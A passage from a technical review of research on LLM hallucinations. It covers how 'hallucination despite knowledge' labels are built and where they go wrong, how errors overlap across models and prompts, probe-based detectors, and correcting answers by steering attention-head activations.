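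The size of the middle group limits how many questions could be mislabelled this way. Questions with a 20% success rate would land in the middle twice as often as they would be labelled HK-. Even if all 816 of Llama's middle questions on TriviaQA were of this kind, only about 400 others would have been mislabelled, out of 7,356 in the HK- group. At a success rate of 5%, however, the chance of five misses is 77%, and the same reasoning allows for up to about 2,800 mislabelled questions, or 38% of the group. That is an upper limit, not an estimate, but six answers aren't enough to rule it out.

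Luck can also make a fact look better known than it is. A question that the model gets right in 90% of samples has a 59% chance of five right answers in a row. Some "known" facts are therefore slightly unreliable, and a small change in the prompt could make the greedy answer wrong.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether their settings affected the labels by labelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions in eight ways. They changed one setting at a time: the worked examples, the temperature (up to 1.5), the number of samples (up to ten) or the length of the answers (up to 20 tokens). On average, pairs of versions agreed on 92% to 94% of labels, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, in comparisons with the version that had no worked examples. If all seven of those comparisons were near 80%, the other comparisons must have averaged roughly 96% to 98%.

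This suggests that the exact temperature and number of samples probably have little effect on the labels. The labels could still be wrong, because all eight versions judge knowledge by what the model generates from nearly the same wording. All eight would count a fact as missing if the model holds it but never generates it.

### Facts that sampling does not reveal

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in versions trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Instead of asking whether the model gives the right answer, they asked whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, they form every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in the right order:

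$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $|\Omega|$ is their number and $S$ is any method of scoring an answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers trained a linear probe on hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

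They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and another language model judged which were right. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it by hand. For every model and every type of question, the probe ranked answers better than any external score, by 40% on average.

One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

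For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The six-answer test would almost certainly have labelled these questions HK-. The 9% falls to 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

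This result does not establish that one HK- label in six is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues chose harder questions than those in TriviaQA, and their probe detects information about the answer, which does not mean the model can recall it. A probe may also rank the right answer first by chance when there are few wrong candidates, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that a single mistake in judging the candidates can change whether a ranking counts as perfect. Still, the result matters for steering, because steering acts on the same hidden states in which the probe found the information. If steering corrects an HK- error, the model may already have encoded the fact.

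The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap is small mainly because it was good at judging whether answers were true when asked. Its probabilities of generating those answers were a much worse guide to their truth. A sampling test depends on those probabilities, so Llama's smaller gap is not good evidence that its HK- labels are safer.

Taking more samples wouldn't solve the problem, because it would find knowledge that a few samples miss but, with very many samples, also count lucky guesses as knowledge. Greedy decoding answered 21% of the questions correctly, while 44% had at least one right answer among the 1,000 samples. Some of the difference must be knowledge that a single answer missed, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that it could also come from guessing. With enough attempts, a model may well name the right record label by accident.

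Rewording the questions is probably a better use of the same effort. Kim and colleagues found that their labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Labels based on ten agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). They recommend ten rewordings with greedy decoding or a low temperature. A study of steering would only need to reword the HK- questions and report separately those that the model gets right at least once.

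### When a right answer counts as wrong

Some labels are wrong because WACK and *HACK* search for an exact match with the reference, which can miss a right answer written differently. If Llama had said that the song has "11" pipers, a search for "Eleven" would have missed it. A miss under the plain prompt can cause a known fact to be labelled an HK- error or placed in the middle group, and a miss under the altered prompt produces a false HK+ error.

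Simhi and colleagues examined 40 supposed hallucinations by hand and found one that was essentially correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 13%. Roberts and colleagues had found that more than a third of the errors they checked on Natural Questions were not real errors. Restricting the data to questions with one short answer probably removes many of these cases.

The problem was worse for models trained to follow instructions, which sometimes used a synonym or gave no answer. For the work on certainty, the researchers therefore removed supposed errors that contained a synonym of the reference answer, shared most of its word stems or differed from it by only a couple of letters. They also removed replies that began "The answer is not". These filters discarded 10% to 45% of the supposed errors. The researchers describe the filters as very harsh, so many of the discarded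 cases were probably real errors.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six examples of certain errors, one for each model, and at least two are defensible answers. One question asks for the term for the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but Gemma answered "species richness", which is more precise. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Such labelling mistakes are especially likely among certain errors, because a model has good reason to be certain of a correct answer, even if the reference list omits it. Anyone studying certain errors should therefore check a sample by hand.

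The limit of five tokens can have a similar effect. A model that starts with "The national animal of Greenland is" reaches the limit before it names the animal. The worked examples make this less likely, and raising the limit to 10 or 20 tokens made little difference in the robustness check. The researchers allowed 10 tokens in the work on certainty. The limit also restricts the labels to facts with very short answers, mostly names, numbers and single terms.

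Calderon and colleagues take eight answers per question at a temperature of 1. They have a language model grade each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or impossible to judge, instead of using exact matching. A question passes if more answers are graded correct than incorrect. Grading with a model takes more computation than exact matching, but it would accept "11" for "Eleven". The majority rule also gives a result for every question with at least one answer graded correct or incorrect, whereas the six-answer procedure drops questions with mixed results.

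Dropping these questions makes the two groups easier to tell apart and removes only 3% to 5% of the questions. But they may be the ones steering influences most. If a model gives the right answer three times out of six, a small change to its hidden states could be enough to make its answer right or wrong. A study that leaves these questions out may therefore underestimate how often steering helps and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

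## How the errors change with the model and the prompt

An HK+ label applies to one model under one altered prompt. If either changes, the model will answer some of the labelled questions correctly and others incorrectly. How many answers change determines whether researchers can reuse a set of errors, or a probe built from it.

### How often known questions go wrong

The table combines rates from Simhi and colleagues (2024) with rates from *HACK*. Each figure is the percentage of known questions on which the model made an HK+ error. The models are Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the questions come from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ).

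| Model and dataset | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma, NQ | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama, NQ | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Mistral, NQ | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 21.8 |

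In the mild settings (all but Snowballing), the models got about 4% to 14% of known questions wrong. The dataset mattered more than the prompt's wording, since Natural Questions produced roughly twice as many errors as TriviaQA. The models may encode the facts in Natural Questions less strongly, or a new prompt may lead them to give a second defensible answer that is marked wrong.

Models also make these errors when the prompt tells them to be truthful. After the instruction "Offer information that is fully correct and factual", Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", although it had answered "pentahedron" under the plain prompt. After a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. These prompts also included fewer worked examples, which could have caused the errors, as with the Arctic fox error.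 The results therefore show only that such instructions don't prevent the errors.

False examples in the prompt raise the HK+ rates to between 11% and 24%. They also change how the models rank, so a ranking holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it. Gemma made the fewest errors in every mild setting but the most on Natural Questions under Snowballing. Llama had the highest rates on Natural Questions in the mild settings and the lowest under Snowballing.

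Low error rates also leave fewer examples for building a correction. Llama's 5.3% rate on TriviaQA amounts to about 840 errors, and Gemma's 3.7% to about 600.

### Whether the same questions go wrong

Two models can have the same error rate and fail on different questions. Simhi and colleagues measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both:

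$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose one model errs on the questions about Greenland, the Java Trench and the five-faced solid, and another errs on the Java Trench and the capital of Australia. They share one of four distinct errors, so the similarity is 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for sets with no errors in common to 1 for identical sets.

For HK+ errors on questions that both models know, *HACK* reports similarities of 0.09 to 0.16 between models. If both models make the same number of errors, 17% to 28% of each model's errors also occur in the other. Two models that each failed on a random 10% of the same questions would have a similarity of about 0.05, so some questions seem to be harder for every model. Most errors are still specific to one model, even though the models know many of the same facts. Their sets of known questions have a similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA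 and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

Within a single model, the HK+ errors made under different prompt settings have a similarity of 0.29 to 0.47. If two prompts produced the same number of errors, 45% to 64% of the errors under one would recur under the other.

Until someone recomputes the scores, they can't safely be used to conclude that changing the model matters more than changing the prompt, because the paper describes different denominators for the two comparisons. Between settings, it divides the shared errors by all the HK+ errors in either setting. Between models, it describes dividing by all the questions that are not HK- for the two models, which would make the scores much smaller. The published scores are too high to fit that description. At most 6.4% of known TriviaQA questions became errors in these settings, so the shared errors could not amount to 9% of them. The researchers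 may have used the first denominator both times and described the second comparison wrongly.

Even a small change to the prompt can greatly change which errors occur. Within the Realistic setting, the errors under different prompts had a similarity of 0.30 to 0.50, about the same as the similarity between settings. The HK+ errors on a list therefore depend partly on the exact words that came before each question.

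### Why a probe can carry over between prompts

Probes trained under one prompt worked nearly as well under another, even though the errors vary so much. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to separate HK+ errors from correct answers, using up to 1,000 examples of each and the hidden state at the answer's last token in layer 15. In *HACK*, a probe trained in one setting and tested in another came within five percentage points of a probe trained in the test setting. In the 2024 paper, a harder change, from Snowballing to Alice-Bob, led to an average loss of about 5%.

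These results are compatible with the low overlap because the probe's input is a hidden state, not a list of questions. Let $m_q$ be the model's preference for the right answer to question $q$ over its strongest rival, and let $d_{q,p}$ be the amount by which prompt $p$ changes that preference. The model errs when

$$m_q+d_{q,p}<0.$$

Two prompts can cause a model to answer different questions incorrectly. If the hidden state has similar features whenever a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, one probe can detect the errors under both prompts.

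*HACK* concludes that the errors share an underlying mechanism. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the probe responds to something that accompanies many errors, such as a low probability for the chosen answer. Comparing the probe with a plain certainty score would help separate the two explanations. A strict test would also keep all training questions out of the test set, because many of the same errors recur under both prompts.

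A five-point loss can also be larger than it sounds. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe that falls from 70% to 65% has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Probes transfer less well between token positions. Simhi and colleagues trained probes at the end of Mistral's answer and applied them at the end of the question. On TriviaQA, probes at some layers reached 60% to 70% accuracy, but on Natural Questions accuracy stayed low. Probes trained at the end of the question worked better. This matters for steering because steering has to act before the model finishes its answer, while the good results across prompts come from hidden states recorded afterwards.

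Probes also need to be trained on the model's own errors. Many studies instead build a generic dataset by having a language model write a plausible false answer to each question, then feed those answers to the model under study. Probes trained on such data were always worse at detecting HK+ errors than probes trained on the model's own mistakes.

### Certain errors in different versions of a model

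Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changes the probability a model assigns to its wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In Mistral-Instruct, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. If the models declined to answer whenever this probability was below 0.5, the base model would still make about a fifth of these errors, and the tuned model would still make at least a fifth of its own.

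The share of errors that count as certain doesn't rise so consistently, because the threshold is different for each model:

| Measure and dataset | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability, NQ | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy, NQ | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Instruction tuning made high-certainty errors more common in three of these four comparisons and less common in the other. The 9% to 43% range in *HACK* covers both base and instruction-tuned models. The problem also persisted in a larger model, as the HK+ errors of Gemma-2-27B were about as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

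Certain errors recur across prompts more often than other HK+ errors. Simhi and colleagues compared the certain errors under pairs of Realistic prompts, then did the same with random subsets of equal size, drawn 10,000 times from all the HK+ errors under each prompt. On Natural Questions, the certain errors had an average similarity of 0.13 to 0.41, depending on the model and the measure, compared with 0.04 to 0.14 for the random subsets. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports the same pattern on TriviaQA. With first-token probability as the measure, Llama's certain errors had a similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for random subsets.

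Random variation alone can't explain this result, but the result doesn't prove that certain errors have a separate cause. A small change of wording is less likely to reverse a strong preference for a wrong answer than a weak one, so certain errors would recur more often even if all HK+ errors had the same cause. Labelling mistakes could add to the effect, since a valid alternative answer marked as wrong may recur under several prompts.

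### Errors despite knowledge in newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models on a benchmark called TrapQA. Each of the 2,925 questions in its main part describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a detail that rules one of them out. The model has to choose between the two names without searching the web. The paper illustrates this with a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, where the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein.

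Each item also has two supporting questions, asked separately. One tests the fact that rules out the wrong person, and the other tests whether the detail fits the right one. If the model answers both correctly but chooses the wrong name, it had access to the relevant facts and failed to apply them.

| Model and mode | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both supporting answers are right | Share of wrong choices with both supporting answers right |
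|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

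The last column can mislead. Gemini has the highest share there because it answered both supporting questions correctly for at least 97% of the items, which leaves few errors that missing knowledge could explain. The middle column better shows how often a model chooses wrongly despite answering both supporting questions correctly. DeepSeek Chat did so on more than a third of such items, where guessing between two names would be wrong half the time. Missing knowledge still mattered. With low thinking, Claude's error rate was 40% when it missed at least one supporting question, about twice its rate when it got both right.

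More reasoning before the answer cut errors sharply for Claude and DeepSeek and slightly for GPT, but increased them slightly for Gemini. Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rate can't be fairly ranked against the others. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%, so the models could compare the two people when given the facts.

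Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that were more common in the training data. They could not measure how common these associations were, but they ruled out a simple preference for famous names. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of questions, yet every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest.

The results show that larger models also make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. These are not strictly HK+ errors, though, because TrapQA tests the underlying facts separately, and a model could know both facts and still combine them incorrectly.

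A second part of TrapQA suggests that different models can also share many errors. It has 500 everyday choices in which a tempting option conflicts with something in the prompt, such as walking to a trailer inspection without the trailer. Claude got 81 wrong, GPT 44, Gemini 18 and DeepSeek 182. At least one model failed on 211 of the questions, so DeepSeek answered only 29 of those correctly. At least 52 of Claude's 81 errors were therefore on questions that DeepSeek also missed, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The Jaccard similarity between the two models' errors is at least 0.25. The researchers wrote each question around a particular wrong answer, which probably explains why the errors coincide. Models may differ less on questions with an obvious trap than on ordinary trivia.

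### When detectors meet new data

Probes that work across prompts may still fail on a different dataset. Studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise articles or turn structured data into text. The hallucinations in RAGTruth are faithfulness errors. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text outputs and about half of its other outputs, so the researchers tried a rule that flagged every data-to-text output and nothing else. The rule scored 0.71, while the published detectors scored 0.70 to 0.75.

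This suggests that the detectors were partly recognising the task. A simple linear probe on the hidden states had the same problem, scoring 0.80 on the three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each one alone. Five methods trained or tuned on RAGTruth had overall scores between 0.48 and 0.55 when tested on another dataset, SQuAD.

Simhi and colleagues tested their probes under easier conditions, since only the text before the question changed while the model, the source of the questions and the answer format stayed the same. Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD changes several of these at once. Testing a probe trained on TriviaQA on Natural Questions, with the model and prompt fixed, would help show which change makes probes perform worse.

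The problem is not limited to hidden states. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text. Let $\phi(q)$ and $\phi(r)$ be the embeddings of a question and a response, each scaled to length one. The method takes the direction from question to response and compares it with the average direction $\hat\mu$ for correct responses:

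$$\Gamma(q,r)=\frac{\phi(r)-\phi(q)}{\lVert\phi(r)-\phi(q)\rVert}\cdot\hat\mu.$$

A low value suggests a hallucination. When $\hat\mu$ and the test examples came from the same dataset, AUROC was 0.99 for question answering and 0.68 for dialogue, both from the HaluEval benchmark, and 0.76 for TruthfulQA. When $\hat\mu$ came from another of the three datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 and averaged 0.50. The datasets' average directions were nearly perpendicular, so a direction that identified correct answers in one dataset was little use in another.

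Marín blames the way researchers build benchmarks. HaluEval's false answers come from a model told to invent them, so a detector may learn that style of writing. As evidence, Marín reports that a single direction reached 0.96 on 142 items about finance, medicine and law for which a person wrote the false answers, and lost only 3.8% between domains. This evidence is weak because a language model wrote the correct answers, so the detector may have separated human from machine writing. TruthfulQA's false answers are also human-written, yet the method failed to transfer to or from that dataset.

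Errors despite knowledge are hard to detect even when the dataset stays the same. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to the TrapQA scientist questions. Detectors that use hidden states scored 0.57 to 0.66, and those that use uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. Another method scored 0.99, but it checked the answers against both scientists' profiles, which contained the facts.

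### When to make calibration data afresh

Calibration data are the labelled answers that researchers use to fit a probe, set a certainty threshold or build a steering vector. How much of this work they must repeat depends on what has changed:

| What changes | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The altered prompt | Collect the HK+ errors again and reset the certainty thresholds. Keep the knowledge labels, which depend only on the plain prompt. Keep the probe if it passes a test on new answers. |
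| The layer or token position | Record new hidden states and refit the probe. |
| The dataset, task or domain | Label new questions and refit the probe, unless a test shows that the old one still works. |
| The model, including its size or an instruction-tuned version | Redo everything, starting with the six answers to the plain prompt. |

A new model requires the most work because it stores different facts and makes different errors. Its hidden states also don't correspond to the old model's in any fixed way, so the weights of a probe trained on the old model have no clear meaning when applied to them.

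The test of an old probe needs enough answers to detect a realistic loss of accuracy. If a probe gets 70% of 200 new answers right, its true accuracy could be about six points higher or lower, so the test could easily miss a five-point loss. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about three points. As Dubanowska and colleagues recommend, the test should also include a naive rule based on an obvious feature of the data, such as the type of task. If the rule does as well as the probe, the probe may not be detecting errors at all.

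## Building a correction that acts on hidden states

Most methods that correct answers by editing hidden states build on *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). On TruthfulQA, the paper reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between how accurately a probe could tell true answers from false ones and how often LLaMA-7B gave a true answer. This suggested that shifting the model's activations might lead it to give true answers it otherwise would not.

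### The basic recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Collect activations for right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues ran the model on 5,918 pairs of a TruthfulQA question and an answer, each labelled true or false, and recorded the output of every attention head at the answer's last token.
2. Choose where to intervene. They trained a linear probe on each head's output. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
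3. For each chosen head, subtract the average output for wrong answers from the average for right answers.
4. Add the resulting vector to the head's output every time the model produces a token.

If $h$ is a head's original output, $F$ the average for right (factual) answers, $H$ the average for wrong (hallucinated) ones and $\alpha$ the strength, the edited vector is

$$h'=h+\alpha(F-H).$$

A strength of 1 would move a vector at the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average, and a strength of 5 would move it five times as far. Li and colleagues instead scale the direction to length one and multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so their strength of 15 or 20 can't be compared with a strength of 5 in the formula above.

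In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues follow this recipe with 48 heads. $H$ depends on the type of error being corrected, so they average over HK+ errors to build an HK+ correction and over HK- errors to build an HK- correction. They take 1,000 examples of each label and use 70% to build the correction, 10% to choose settings and 20% to test it, repeating this with three random splits.

Any average difference between the two groups of examples ends up in the vector. HK- questions probably concern more obscure subjects than the questions a model answers correctly, so a vector built from them may partly represent obscurity. TruthfulQA reduces this problem because each question comes with both true and false answers, so the topic largely cancels out. But the model didn't write those answers, and its hidden states may be different when it makes its own errors.

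### When an edit changes the answer

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model scores each possible answer by multiplying each number by that answer's corresponding weight and adding the results. The weights are (1, 0) for "polar bear", (0, 1) for "Arctic fox" and (2, −3) for "musk ox". On the Greenland question the hidden state is (1, 2), so "Arctic fox" scores highest and the model gives the wrong answer.

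Suppose the average state is (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1).

| Strength | Hidden state | Polar bear | Arctic fox | Musk ox | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −4 | Arctic fox |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Polar bear |
| 2 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 10 | Musk ox |

The model gives the right answer when the strength of the edit is between 1/3 and 1. A weaker edit leaves the original error in place, and a stronger one replaces it with a new error.

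In general, let $u_R$ and $u_W$ be the weights of the right answer and of a wrong one. The right answer scores higher after the edit if

$$(u_R-u_W)\cdot h+\alpha\,(u_R-u_W)\cdot(F-H)>0.$$

The first term is the model's original preference, which is negative when the model favours the wrong answer. The second term can offset that preference only if the steering vector raises the right answer's score more than the wrong answer's.

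Sometimes steering can't correct the answer at any strength. In the Java Trench question, the hidden state is (1, 1) and the weights are (1, 3) for "Indian" and (2, 5) for "Pacific", so the scores are 4 and 7. Steering with the same vector changes them to $4-\alpha$ and $7-\alpha$, so "Pacific" stays three points ahead however strong the edit. A third answer can also prevent the correction. If "musk ox" had started at 0 instead of −4 and risen at the same rate, it would have overtaken "polar bear" at a strength of 0.2, before "polar bear" could overtake "Arctic fox".

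A fixed vector can only produce "Indian Ocean" if the shift favours that answer, which is more likely when the model has already computed some support for it. In a real model, later layers transform the edited state in complex ways, so the scores don't change linearly. Still, Li and colleagues found that their main score rose and then fell as the shift was made stronger.

### What the original method achieved

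That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". To measure side effects, Li and colleagues also recorded the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. They compared several directions, each at its own best strength:

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful and informative | Cross-entropy |
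|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| Weights of the probe | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Difference of averages | 42.3% | 2.41 |

The random direction barely helped, so the gain came from this particular vector and not from disturbing the model. But the edit also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity is another way to express cross-entropy, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the cross-entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the edit raised perplexity from 8.7 to 11.1.

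The difference of averages may not always be the best direction. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of vector the same length, and the probe's direction did slightly better overall.

Putting solved examples in the prompt worked better than steering. In a comparison that limited each method to 5% of the questions, examples raised the joint score to 49.5%, steering raised it to 43.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%. Steering had a larger effect on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, raising its score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

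Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA vector to other datasets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, which is much easier than producing the answer. The study also did not separate errors by whether the model had stored the fact.

### Which part of the model to edit

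An edit can act on single attention heads, the combined output of a layer's attention block, the feed-forward block or the residual stream. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues tried all four in Llama-2-7B, using TriviaQA questions that the model could answer under a plain prompt. The model got about half of these questions wrong when the prompt included three false examples. The study compared a fixed edit, which changed the same places for every question, with a conditional edit, which acted only where a sufficiently accurate probe predicted an error.

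| Component | Right answers, fixed | Perplexity, fixed | Right answers, conditional | Perplexity, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.4% | 8.4 | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| Attention block | 57.0% | 8.3 | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| Feed-forward block | 50.1% | 8.6 | 49.4% | 8.5 |
| Single heads | 51.4% | 8.4 | 49.8% | 8.4 |
| Residual stream | 13.9% | 86.1 | 62.2% | 8.5 |

The researchers recommend editing the attention block, which helped without damaging the model's ability to handle ordinary text. Editing the residual stream gave the best result when the edit was conditional, but a terrible one when it was fixed. All the edits had a strength of 5, which is a large change to the residual stream because it carries everything the model has computed so far. A weaker fixed edit there might have done less harm.

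The setup also has a stronger form of the Snowballing prompts' weakness. The label "wrong answer" came before each false example's answer and before the blank for the model to fill in, so some of the improvement may come from making the model ignore that label.

Editing only some heads appears to be worthwhile. Li and colleagues' joint score was 35.4% when they edited every head and 42.3% when they edited only the selected ones. It is less clear how much the exact selection matters. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several selections on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, always adding the same kind of vector. The joint score was 62.0% with no edit, 65.8% with random heads, 69.0% with the heads that Li and colleagues' probes would pick and 74.2% with the new method's heads. Editing random heads thus gave more than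 half of the gain from editing the probe-selected heads.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REAL* that linear probes are a poor way to choose attention heads because a head's output mixes many functions. For each head, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the output into a short sequence of codes and reconstructs it. The training also pushes the codes for right and wrong answers apart. Two small networks then estimate how likely each sequence is for a right answer and for a wrong one, and the head's score is the AUROC from comparing the two estimates. The method edits the heads with the highest scores, and the edit is stronger for heads that score higher.

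In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads this method selected had little in common with the 48 selected by linear probes. Across eight models, the method improved on Inference-Time Intervention by 20% on average and by up to 81.5%. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise a score from 50 to 60. Since quite different sets of heads can work, a head's selection is weak evidence that the model stores or checks facts there.

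### Before or after the answer

Li and colleagues compute their vector from activations recorded after a complete answer, but add it before the model has written one. In a 2024 comparison, Simhi and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch by computing the vector from the states just before the answer. The two kinds of vector were equally good at making the model rank the right answer higher. But vectors from the earlier states led to more right answers in generated text and raised perplexity less. Simhi and colleagues tested this only on questions with a supplied passage, so the result may not hold for closed-book questions.

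States recorded after the answer are much easier to classify. In the same tests with a passage, probes reached over 90% accuracy in most layers once the prompt included the answer, though they may partly be detecting the answer itself. *HACK* still computes its vectors at the last token of the answer, so vectors from earlier states might work better than the ones it tested.

The position of the edit matters too. Huang explains that the model uses the state at the prompt's last token to predict the first token of the answer. Changing that state alone might be enough to turn "Arctic" into "Polar". Repeating the edit at each new token, as Li and colleagues do, also affects the rest of the answer. Editing the states at every prompt token changes the stored information that all later tokens draw on. Editing more positions gives the correction more chances to work, but presumably also makes damage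 more likely.

### Adapting the edit to the question

In the worked example, the right strength for one question could be too weak or too strong for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that several studies have found this with real models. The conditional edit that made the residual stream intervention work is a simple remedy, because it changes a state only when a probe predicts an error.

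*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) varies the strength more gradually. One factor weakens the edit when a state already resembles the desired behaviour. A second factor, called a gate, weakens it on unfamiliar prompts. The gate measures how far the prompt's last hidden state is from the nearest examples of undesired behaviour and finds the percentile $r$ of this distance among reference prompts. Up to a chosen percentile $p$, the edit keeps its full strength. Beyond that, the strength falls in a straight line to zero:

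$$g=\begin{cases}1 & r\le p\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{1-p} & r>p.\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.9$, a prompt at the 95th percentile would receive half the usual edit. This protects questions the correction wasn't built for, but it would complicate a test of transfer. If HK- questions produced states far from the HK+ examples, the gate would switch off an HK+ correction, and the measured transfer would be zero whatever effect the vector would have had without the gate.

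Liao and colleagues adapt both the heads and the vector. Their method, QRAE, measures how well a head separates right from wrong answers to a particular question:

$$s=\frac{\lVert\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\rVert^2}{\sigma^{+}+\sigma^{-}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the head's average outputs for right and wrong answers, $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are their variances, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A new question has no labelled answers, so a small network predicts the score from the question's activations. The method edits the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores. A second network adjusts the usual difference of averages for each question. Its training rewards adjustments that make the model favour right answers over wrong ones, and the best answer over other right ones.

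On TruthfulQA, QRAE raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's joint score from 62.0% to 85.1%, while Inference-Time Intervention reached 69.0%. Most of QRAE's gain came from the adjusted vectors, which reached 83.3% without the new selection of heads. Adding that selection raised the score by only 1.8 points. This suggests that the direction of the edit matters more than its location, at least when the direction can vary by question.

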